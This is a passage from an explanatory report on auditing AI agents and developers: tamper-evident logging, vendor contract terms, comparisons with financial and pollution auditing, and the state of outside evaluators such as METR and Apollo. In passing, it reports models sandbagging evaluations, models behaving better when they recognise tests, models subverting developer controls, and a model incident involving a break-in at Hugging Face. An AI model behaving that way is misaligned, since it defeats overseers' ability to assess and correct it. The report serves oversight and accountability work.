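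An outside witness makes it possible to detect edits to the log, even by an administrator who holds every key. At fixed intervals, the logging software sends its latest digest to another party, such as an auditor or a customer, which keeps a copy. Anyone can then check the log against that copy to see whether earlier entries have changed. The witness receives only digests, so it never sees the records themselves.

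Ghanem borrows this design from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. The design arranges the digests in a tree with a single root digest at the top. Proving that an entry belongs to a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* digests, or about 20 for a million entries. Another proof shows that today's log adds to yesterday's without changing the existing entries, which makes it hard to show different versions of the log to different people.

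Entries can still be changed until the software sends the next digest. If it sends one every night, someone could alter Monday morning's entry that afternoon. Whoever writes the records can also make false entries from the start. A vendor could log a safety check that never ran, and the witness would protect that entry like any other.

Attested hardware guards against invented records. Some processors have a protected area, called an *enclave*, that the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The agent runs inside it, and the processor issues a signed report containing a digest of the agent's code and configuration. The key that signs the agent's records is tied to this report, so a valid signature shows that the record came from that code. In Ghanem's protocol, an auditor compares the digest in the report with the published one, confirms that the key is tied to the report, and checks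 each record's signature and its place in the witnessed log. The auditor then repeats the agent's checks using different models and tools.

A vendor can then invent a record only by breaking the enclave or obtaining the hardware maker's signing key. Both are possible, and Ghanem notes that such hardware has a history of weaknesses. The enclave also doesn't ensure that the inputs are true. If a fraudster sends the agent a forged delivery receipt, the enclave will produce a genuine record that the agent read it.

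For the purchasing agent, an outside witness is probably enough. Detecting the four faults in Ghanem's example doesn't require attested hardware, which matters only if the operator suspects that someone will invent records before the witness receives their digest. Without the witness, even a good auditor can miss rewritten logs. Ghanem considers an auditor that is appointed and paid by a regulator and uses models unrelated to the agent's, but relies on logs the vendor controls. He calculates that it would find and report 85.9% of the hidden instructions that the agent missed, all of the duplicate invoices and none of the rewritten logs. The 85.9% figure depends on his assumed inputs, while the result for rewritten logs requires only the assumption that edits to such logs leave no trace.

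A witness also serves the operator's own interests. Without one, an operator that accuses the vendor of a fault has no good answer if the vendor replies that the operator's staff could have edited the log.

Better evidence makes privacy harder to protect, because records that nobody can secretly alter are also difficult to correct or delete, and they may contain personal data. Ghanem suggests protecting from alteration only the records that an audit opinion depends on. For the purchasing agent, these would include the matching results, exceptions and approvals, but not every draft email.

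### An intact record can still be incomplete

None of these techniques shows that a log covers everything it should. The verification company Certisyn had to exclude 82 of its 3,413 web addresses because its software sometimes stopped at a size limit and might have read only part of those pages. Even a signed, witnessed or attested digest of a truncated page is evidence only about the part the software read.

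Comparing lengths can also fail to detect tampering. It would have missed 294 of Certisyn's 298 changed pages, and it would miss Friday's edit, because "mismatch" and "resolved" both have eight letters. Certisyn's figures describe web pages and do not predict how often edits to invoice logs would keep the same length, but they are a reason to compare digests rather than file sizes or numbers of entries.

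Ghanem would attach a statement of scope to every record that supports an audit opinion, covering whether the reading finished, which set of items it came from, and what it left out and why. For the exception log, the statement might be that the agent read all 4,200 invoices from the supplier portal in March, and that the log leaves out 31 paper invoices because another team handled them. Without such a statement, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record contains. Ghanem keeps this separate from the grade for evidence because the completeness of a record doesn't determine how well it is protected from alteration.

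The statement can be wrong, so the operator should compare the log with a record that neither the agent nor its vendor writes. For the purchasing department, the bank's record of payments is a good choice. If the bank made 4,180 payments in March and the log contains 4,163, someone has to find out how the other 17 were approved. Numbering the entries helps reveal deletions, but not payments that never reached the log.

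The log should also record which rules were running. Ghanem mentions a guardrail package that shipped with most of its rules silently unloaded. If an operator had logged only the package's name and version, the record would have been accurate, but the operator could not have told from it that most of the rules were not running.

### Terms to put in the contract

An operator can build a witnessed log of its own traffic without anyone's permission, but it needs the vendor's agreement to get the vendor's records. Patel, in *How to Govern Externally Provided AI*, warns that checks before signing capture a single moment, while vendors keep adding features that may change a product's risks or legal status. A contract should therefore cover what happens after the purchase. These terms would give an operator the most leverage:

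| Term | What it should specify | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Export of logs | Raw records sent as events happen, including alarms, filter decisions and the model version that answered | The vendor or layer supplier decides which faults the operator hears about |
| Notice of changes | Changes to models, filters, thresholds and features, with time to test them | The layer catches fewer faults after an update, and the operator looks for the cause in its own systems |
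| Fixed versions | A named model that stays unchanged until an agreed date | The vendor sends requests to a model that the operator has never tested |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | A number of hours or days, and the event that starts the clock | The operator keeps running a system that the vendor knows to be faulty |
| Audit rights | Who may audit, how often, what they may examine and whether they may plant faults | The operator has only the vendor's word that a control works |
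| Help on exit | Copies of logs, rules and labelled test cases, and continued access during the move | The operator cannot afford to leave, so its complaints carry little weight |

How much these terms protect the operator depends on their details. If the period for reporting an incident starts when the vendor finishes its investigation, the vendor controls the deadline. It is better to start the period when the vendor first suspects that the incident affects the operator, and to accept an incomplete first report. A right to export logs is similarly weak if the vendor may delete them after 30 days and the operator has to request each one.

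OpenAI and Google already do only part of what is on the list. OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before it retires a model, but that notice does not cover changes to a filter. Google reroutes requests automatically, so naming a model in a request does not fix the version. An operator that needs a fixed version should ask for requests to fail when that version is unavailable. A buyer should also look for clauses that shorten the usual notice, as Cursor's contract did after a change of ownership.

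Patel also recommends guaranteed performance thresholds, with agreed steps if the product falls below them. For a governance layer, the thresholds should cover both the faults it catches and the false alarms it raises, since a layer could catch every fault by flagging everything. Patel advises against relying on a vendor's assurances or internal monitoring, so the operator should do both measurements itself.

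A single contract may not cover everyone who holds evidence. Patel notes that companies often buy models through a platform such as Google's or Microsoft's, and that the platform and the model's developer each have their own terms. If only the developer keeps the records of a safety filter, the operator can't get them through a right to the platform's logs. The same problem arises when a layer supplier runs its checks on another company's model, so the operator should ask the supplier which of these rights it has obtained from that company.

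The AI Act helps with some of these agreements. *Article 25*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider will receive. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that this is meant to let providers that depend on outside suppliers comply fully with the Act. The duty doesn't apply to tools and components offered to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

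An operator benefits directly if it is also the provider, for example when it builds its own agent to screen job applications. An operator that buys a finished system is not a party to the agreement, so it has to negotiate its own. It may become a provider later, for instance by using a general-purpose assistant for a high-risk task. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. Operators should look for such a statement before putting a general-purpose product to a new use.

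Many operators are too small to negotiate with a large model vendor, but templates may help them know what to ask for. SCL's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) covers the provider's record-keeping, technical documentation and transparency towards deployers. The European AI Office may also publish voluntary model terms for agreements between suppliers and providers of high-risk systems. A vendor can still refuse such terms. A small operator that cannot get them should put the enforcement point and the log in its own systems, and avoid giving the agent any task that the operator could not explain from those records alone.

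### What published guidance leaves open

Operators often rely on auditors or official guidance to decide whether a vendor's controls are good enough. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists in detail what auditors should check at companies that develop models. It calls for independent audits at least once a year. Auditors should obtain reports under established schemes, such as SOC 2 and ISO 42001, where these are available. They must also confirm that the scope covers training, data and deployment, and that someone independent has verified that earlier faults were fixed.

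Some of these checks cover completeness and tampering well. For example, auditors compare the vendor's list of models with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems to test whether the list is complete. They also verify that the vendor signs its model files and validates them before use. The guidelines require less of logs that record how customers and their software use a model. Under the policy on interface security, auditors should ensure that the vendor collects logs of all activity and reviews them regularly. A vendor could meet that requirement with logs that its own administrators can rewrite. An operator that receives a favourable audit report should therefore ask who could have altered the logs behind it, and whether the auditor tested for this.

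The British government published its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) on 8 September for people who design, buy or run AI products. Its guidance follows the Orange Book, which sets out how government departments manage risk. The law firm TLT (2026) counts nine categories of risk in the toolkit, including accountability, security and technical robustness.

The toolkit relies on self-assessment. According to Ghanem, its suggested measures include testing by people independent of the project team, logging that makes a system auditable, and preserving material for forensic or legal review. The toolkit does not specify how independent the testers should be, or require that changes to the logs be detectable. A department could record all three measures as complete and lower its estimate of remaining risk, even if the testers used the same model as the agent and the project team could still edit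 the preserved logs.

Ghanem proposes recording the grades for principal, substrate and evidence independence beside each measure in the department's risk workbook. This would take little time and would show which logs are weak. It would not reveal missing entries, so the workbook also needs a note of what each log covers.

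## How far does the comparison with financial auditing hold?

An operator reading a favourable audit report on its model vendor is in much the same position as an investor reading a company's audited accounts. Neither can inspect the company directly, and both rely on an auditor whom the company usually pays. Investors still trust audited accounts enough to buy shares based on them, so many proposals for AI auditing borrow from finance. Whether this works depends on which parts of a financial audit earn that trust and whether AI auditing has anything similar.

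### What makes a financial audit work

In a financial audit, an independent accounting firm examines a company's financial statements and then gives an opinion on them or states that it cannot give one. Many of the US rules that protect this opinion come from the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, which Congress passed months after the energy company Enron collapsed. Congress has since amended the Act, but a February 2023 compilation still contains its sections on auditor independence and the inspection of auditors.

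An auditor needs a standard to compare the accounts with. The Act lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, recognise accounting principles written by a private body. Two auditors who examine the same sale should therefore apply the same rule about when to count the revenue. Most of the private body's trustees must have no ties to an accounting firm during their service or in the two years before it.

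A company pays its auditor, but its managers don't choose the firm. The audit committee appoints the auditor, sets the fee and settles disputes between the auditor and management. The committee's members are directors who may not take consulting fees from the company or be otherwise affiliated with it. The company must provide whatever money the committee decides the audit needs, and stock exchanges may not list a company that breaks these rules.

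The Act also limits what else an auditor can gain from a client. While auditing a company, a firm may not keep that company's books, design its financial software, run its internal audit or provide several other services. The company's audit committee must approve most other non-audit work in advance. The lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must step aside after five consecutive years. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

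Auditors face inspection too. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body outside the government. The SEC appoints its five members, of whom exactly two must be current or former certified accountants. To audit a public company, a firm must register with the PCAOB and disclose how much each client pays it for auditing and for other services. The PCAOB inspects firms that regularly audit more than 100 public companies every year, and the others at least every three years. Firms must keep their working papers for seven years so that others can follow how they reached an opinion. The PCAOB chooses which audits to examine and publishes its findings, but criticism of a firm's quality control stays confidential if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months.

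Public companies fund most of this through a levy. If the PCAOB has to raise an amount *B* and company *i* has an average market value of *m*ᵢ, the company's basic share is

*B* × *m*ᵢ / Σ*m*ⱼ,

where the sum covers all the companies that pay. A company with 1% of the total market value pays 1% of the levy, whatever the inspectors think of its auditor. A company's directors can therefore replace its auditor, but they cannot replace the auditor's inspector or cut the inspector's pay.

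The last two protections are access and liability. An auditor depends on the client for information, so the Act prohibits executives from fraudulently misleading or coercing the auditor. The chief executive and finance chief must certify each annual and quarterly report and confirm that they have told the auditor about significant weaknesses in internal controls and any fraud by managers. The PCAOB can discipline auditors, and breaking its rules carries the same penalties as breaking the main US law on securities trading.

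AI auditing has only parts of this system, judging largely by the account that Brundage and colleagues gave of current practice in January 2026:

| Feature of a financial audit | Equivalent in AI auditing | What exists or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards | Partial | Standards cover the management and security of AI systems, but none settles how safe a model's behaviour must be |
| Independent directors who hire the auditor | None in general use | Developers negotiate individual contracts, and the terms rarely become public |
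| Ban on selling certain other services | None in general use | An evaluator may also sell the developer advice or tools |
| Rotation and cooling-off periods | None in general use | Staff can move between evaluators and developers |
| Inspection of auditors | None | No body re-examines evaluators' work as the PCAOB re-examines audits |
| Access to information | Partial | Developers decide what to show, and can influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment |
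| Liability | Partial | Contracts and general law may apply, but evaluators may themselves need legal protection when they test a system in good faith |

### An audit regime for frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose ways to fill most of these gaps at companies that develop frontier AI, which they define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the most capable. Auditors would verify specific claims, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. They would also evaluate the company's systems and practices against its own safety policies, any regulations that apply, and industry best practice.

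The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, from faulty code to pursuit of the wrong goal; theft of models or user data; and wider social effects, such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its safety decisions and the models that only its staff use. A test of one model can miss risks that arise from how these parts fit together. For instance, a model might refuse to help with cyberattacks in every test, but weak security could let someone steal its files and remove the safeguard.

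Such an audit requires far more access than evaluators usually get. Depending on the scope, the auditors would interview staff and examine a model's internals, its training, the allocation of computing power and the records of the company's decisions. To protect secrets, a few auditors might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. Alternatively, an AI system might summarise material that the company could not share directly, although a summary by the developer's own model could leave out what that model tends to miss.

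The higher an audit's AI Assurance Level (AAL), on a scale from 1 to 4, the less the auditors have to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best that current practice achieves, as the minimum for all frontier AI, although auditors at this level can report mainly on the properties of a particular system. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, where auditors would get more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and cover risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, which are not yet feasible, auditors would verify more of their assumptions directly, eventually enough to rule out serious deception. Publishing the level would at least let an operator tell a deep investigation from a review of the company's paperwork.

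Several of the proposed safeguards come from finance. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between auditors and developers, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley rule covers only moves from the audit firm to the client. A developer could correct factual errors in a draft report, much as an accounting firm can respond to a draft PCAOB inspection report. A non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval.

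The proposal is less definite about money, since it would let audits start before there are new ways of paying auditors. It also leaves open who would make developers take part. US public companies must be audited, but a developer that volunteers for a demanding AI audit bears costs that its rivals avoid. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and want insurers and government buyers to reward audited companies. Some of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI systems, and these could gain business if audits became normal. This possible gain is a reason to want evidence that such audits find serious faults, but not a reason to reject the plan.

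The framework does not cover operators, but it still affects them. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on a frontier model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. The purchasing department's auditor can check whether the agent matched invoices correctly last month, but has to rely on the vendor's account of how the model's filters work.

### Where the comparison breaks down

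A financial auditor can object that a company booked a sale too early because an accounting rule specifies when to book it. No comparable rule sets how often a model may obey a hidden instruction before the model counts as unsafe. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditing needs meaningful standards and strong incentives to comply with them. Checking developers against their own policies is a reasonable start, but a developer that promises little can pass more easily than one that promises a lot.

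Another difference is that a conclusion about a model can stop being true when the developer changes a filter, while last year's accounts stay accurate after the company launches a new product. The closest precedent in finance is the treatment of internal controls, which also change during the year. As passed in 2002, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires executives to evaluate these controls within the 90 days before each report and to disclose significant changes made after the evaluation. AI developers' executives could likewise certify, after every major update, which of the audited safeguards had changed. They would then be answerable between audits, without the auditor having to return every few weeks.

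The hardest difference to remove concerns what a test can establish. Suppose a financial auditor draws *n* of the year's invoices at random and finds no errors. At the usual 95% confidence level, the error rate for the whole year is then below about

3 / *n*,

so a clean sample of 300 puts it below 1%. The calculation works because the sample comes from the same invoices that the auditor's conclusion is about. An AI evaluator who tries 300 invented attacks on a model and sees no failures cannot make the same inference about next month's real attacks, because attackers do not draw theirs from the evaluator's list. *RAIL Guard*'s results, in which a newer model gave safer written answers but made unsafe tool calls about twice as often, show how badly one kind of test can predict another kind of behaviour. Brundage and colleagues add that capable models may deliberately perform below their ability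 during an evaluation, and that companies may tailor their systems to known criteria.

Most of a financial audit concerns events that have already happened, while most of a safety evaluation concerns events that have not. Financial statements do contain some forecasts, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Auditing the purchasing department is in this respect closer to financial auditing than to evaluating frontier AI, because the auditor can sample past invoices, compare them with a written policy and check the results against the bank's records. The comparison with financial auditing therefore holds much better for an operator's record of what its agent did than for a vendor's claim that its model is safe.

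The two fields also differ in who suffers from a bad audit. Congress wrote the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to protect investors, who lose money when accounts are false, so they have reason to want strict auditors. An audit committee represents them, at least roughly. The small firm that paid its staff late because a customer's AI agent held up an invoice has no such representative. Paying suppliers late also leaves the customer with more cash for a while, so its directors might have little interest in auditing how often this happens.

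Customers may not demand strict checks of AI either. Scholl points out in an opinion article, *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, that someone buying a building wants it to have passed a strict fire inspection, because the buyer would lose the building in a fire. Some buyers of AI may instead welcome a product with few restrictions, since much of the harm would fall on others. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers will supply some of the missing pressure, because an insurer that pays for harm to outsiders wants to know how likely that harm is. This works only if the law makes the developer or operator liable and the insurer agrees to cover the harm. Some insurers already exclude harms caused by AI.

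### Does paying the checker change the findings?

A single audit failure cannot show whether it matters who pays the auditor, because nobody can rerun the audit with a different payer. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial that tested this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Plants that disclosed what they paid reported about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, would have cost around 40,000. At such prices, auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

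The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions over two years. About half continued as before. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
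- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at plants that had kept the old arrangement, without warning the auditors that they might. The table gives the results for airborne particles, for which the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

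| Share of readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Random assignment, central pay and repeat measurements | 39% | 14% |

Auditors whom the plants had chosen reported 7% of plants above the particle limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The four changes together cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time, and they reported more violations where the researchers had assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

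The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the fall in water pollution. The estimate drops to 0.11 if the analysis caps the most extreme 1% of readings, so a few very dirty plants account for much of the fall. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

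The regulator's habits probably explain this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant's pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution exceeded the limit by less than half. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up and the others little reason to do anything.

The trial showed that a package of changes including independent payment made auditors much more truthful, but the sample was too small to test each change separately, so it does not establish how much of the effect came from payment. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, although that comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who still need clients will value a reputation for leniency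 even if others sometimes repeat their measurements as a check. Better pay without repeat measurements would leave auditors free to pocket the extra money, and random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of the work.

Gujarat's pollution audits are in some ways a better comparison for AI than financial auditing. Pollution harms neighbours who have no contract with the plant, and the audit report goes to a regulator that can act for them. The plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, much as a developer can prepare for an expected test. But each pollutant had a numerical limit, and a second team could repeat the measurement soon afterwards. Where AI auditors have no such limits or repeat measurements, a regulator could not tell a lenient auditor from a careful one who found nothing.

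Duflo and colleagues estimate a gross cost of $1,300 per plant and a gross benefit of $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years, for example if the people who repeated the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

### Arthur Andersen and the rating agencies

Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron is a famous failure. According to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025), Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and saw signs of fraud but ignored them to avoid upsetting a valuable client. Thousands of people lost jobs and pensions when Enron collapsed.

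The case shows that accounting standards, a compulsory audit and a well-known auditor are not enough to prevent a disaster. It does not show that the consulting fees were the cause, because Andersen would have wanted to keep its audit fees too. Separating the effects of the two fees would require comparing audits of many companies that bought consulting from their auditor with audits of many that did not. Congress nevertheless responded mainly to the consulting fees, by banning auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. It left the audit fee in place, and Duflo and colleagues, writing eleven years later, knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

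Enron is also a test of the idea that reputation keeps auditors honest. According to Scholl, the market did punish Andersen, because its clients abandoned it, but only after the damage was done. The remaining large accounting firms have less to fear, because governments have chosen not to put any of them out of business, since that would leave companies with even fewer to choose from. Scholl gives the example of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, whose accountants paid a fine of just $745,000. Similarly, an AI regulator with only a handful of qualified auditors may hesitate to withdraw accreditation from one of them.

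The credit-rating agencies did a different job from auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into packages and paid an agency to rate how likely investors were to get their money back. According to Scholl, if an agency's analyst doubted that a package deserved the top rating, the bank took it to a more compliant competitor. An agency that kept its standards would have lost business at once, while the penalty for lax ratings was years away and never threatened any agency's survival. The government officially recognized the agencies, but this did not change their incentives.

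Bad ratings alone do not prove that payment corrupted the agencies, because an honest analyst could also have underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time. Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite provide better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, within one agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged loan packages more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two disagreed more about a company's rating when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Neither study is an experiment, but both results are consistent with a conflict of interest.

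Credit rating agencies are a more worrying precedent than Enron for a vendor's safety claims. An evaluator who declares a model safe is making a forecast, as a rating agency does, and can always explain a failure as an honest mistake. Scholl uses this precedent to argue against a system in which developers choose among licensed private firms to verify their AI systems. Assigning verifiers at random would stop developers from shopping around, but Scholl objects that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science of testing.

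The Gujarat trial suggests a partial answer to this objection. Its auditors could not compete for clients in the trial's pool, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. An AI regulator could copy the bonus by planting faults in a test system and paying evaluators according to how many they found. This would reward evaluators for finding known kinds of fault, but might do little to encourage them to look for new ones.

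### Which features carry the weight

Under the old arrangement in Gujarat, auditors falsely cleared more than a quarter of the readings, even though the system had many of the features that people associate with respectable auditing. The regulator certified audit teams and renewed their certificates every two years. Each team needed certain technical qualifications and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, which is stricter than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that audit partners rotate while the firm can stay. Auditors who filed false reports risked losing their certificates.

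Accreditation and rotation therefore seem to have little effect on their own. The features the trial added look more important: the audited company could not choose a lenient auditor, the auditor's pay did not depend on pleasing the company, and someone else repeated part of the work. US financial auditing has a weaker version of the first two, since independent directors hire the auditor but the company still pays. It relies more on the third, through inspectors whom the company neither chooses nor bargains with. AI auditing has no equivalent of these inspections, which are the part of financial auditing most worth copying.

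Inspection can only work with an agreed standard, records of the first auditor's work and access to the same evidence. Without these, a second examiner can disagree with the first but cannot show that the first was wrong. The findings also need to reach someone with the power and the will to act. In Gujarat, more truthful reports led to large cuts in pollution only at plants that could expect severe penalties.

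AI governance can thus learn from how financial auditing oversees its auditors, and from how much can go wrong when that oversight is missing or weak. The risk for AI is that the least important features of financial auditing are also the easiest to introduce. Within a year or two, the industry could have accredited evaluators, standard reports and a rotation rule, while developers still chose their evaluators and nobody repeated the tests. Despite its resemblance to financial auditing, such a system would work more like pollution auditing in Gujarat before the trial.

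## Who chooses, pays and edits the outside evaluators of AI developers today?

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models still choose most of their outside evaluators. They also decide what the evaluators may see, and often have a say in what the evaluators publish. They have less control over the evaluators' funding, because some of the best-known evaluators refuse fees from the companies they assess. Refusing fees removes one reason to be lenient, but evaluators have other reasons if they need a company's permission to see its models.

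### The evaluators and their money

Most specialist evaluators are small non-profits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures models' capabilities and risks, and has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). Apollo Research looks for signs that models secretly work against their developers, and Transluce studies behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Some evaluators are businesses. Vals AI, which tests models on industry-specific work, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced $40 million in new funding in August. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates models through Faculty, its specialist AI unit.

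METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since committed money can take years to arrive, but METR clearly has far more to spend than it did. The companies it has to examine, however, have raised tens of billions.

OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a contractor to review how its models had broken into Hugging Face. METR said it took no payment for the work, and it says on its website that it never accepts compensation for assessing risks. It does accept model access and free usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. A company that disliked a report could stop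 giving METR access to its unreleased models, and METR would find it hard to do its research without them.

METR would probably get no more than a 2 for principal independence on Ghanem's scale, because it has no enforceable right of access and reviewed the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation.

Governments run evaluators too, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI. No developer can cut their budgets, but they also depend on developers for access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes an example. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards and that its own testing had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified high-severity cyber *jailbreak* (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards). AISI was unable to run proper tests on that version, so the public had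 only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

### How long an evaluator gets

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate the Astra model in five business days before its release. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit that schedule, then got only four days. NPR found these details in a disclosure SecureBio made under *AEF-1*, a voluntary standard for the minimum conditions an evaluator should work under. AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

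SecureBio's experience seems to be common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, which almost lets them dictate terms. An evaluator that refuses to test a model in four days may lose the chance to test it at all, and the company can still release the model.

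The Hugging Face review was also short. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the reviewers first spent two days on OpenAI's premises and later returned twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers. One reviewer, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent company has sued OpenAI, so its commentary should be read with some care, but the reviewers themselves reported these limitations.

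Even 20 days would not help an evaluator who arrived too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks come from models that only the developer's staff use, often long before release. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a clever model with the wrong goals will already do harm during training or internal tests.

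As a remedy, Apollo proposes the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works inside the company for months with an employee's access. Apollo would gain work if companies adopted the idea, but its argument about timing holds regardless of who does the evaluating.

### Two promises

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same, with "employee-like access".

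Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. The evaluators can watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work directly because, it says, the work is important and urgent. It says pooled or government sources should fund the work in the long run, and it is discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits, which would use their own funds.

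Accenture has another financial tie to Anthropic besides the fee. Since December 2025 the two companies have run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. If Faculty published a harsh report on Claude, the Accenture colleagues who help sell Claude would have a harder job. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. According to NPR, neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

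OpenAI took longer to settle its arrangements. On 22 September it published four areas it wanted outsiders to assess and seven principles for their work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations. Most of the work concerns *alignment*, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends.

| Assessor | What it examines | One limit on its work |
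|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls in training, testing or internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The pilot lasts six weeks |
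| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internal computations | The main readers are OpenAI's own researchers |

Outside evaluators are getting much more access to OpenAI than they had before. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will receive relevant code, training data and records of the model's reasoning, and can query intermediate versions of models. METR may set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI has agreed to open.

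The access is also much less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who sees a problem the evaluators have missed might mention it over lunch or in a chat channel. Apollo's staff must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list.

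OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These points are fair, but they don't explain why OpenAI promised employee-like access in September and offered narrower access in November.

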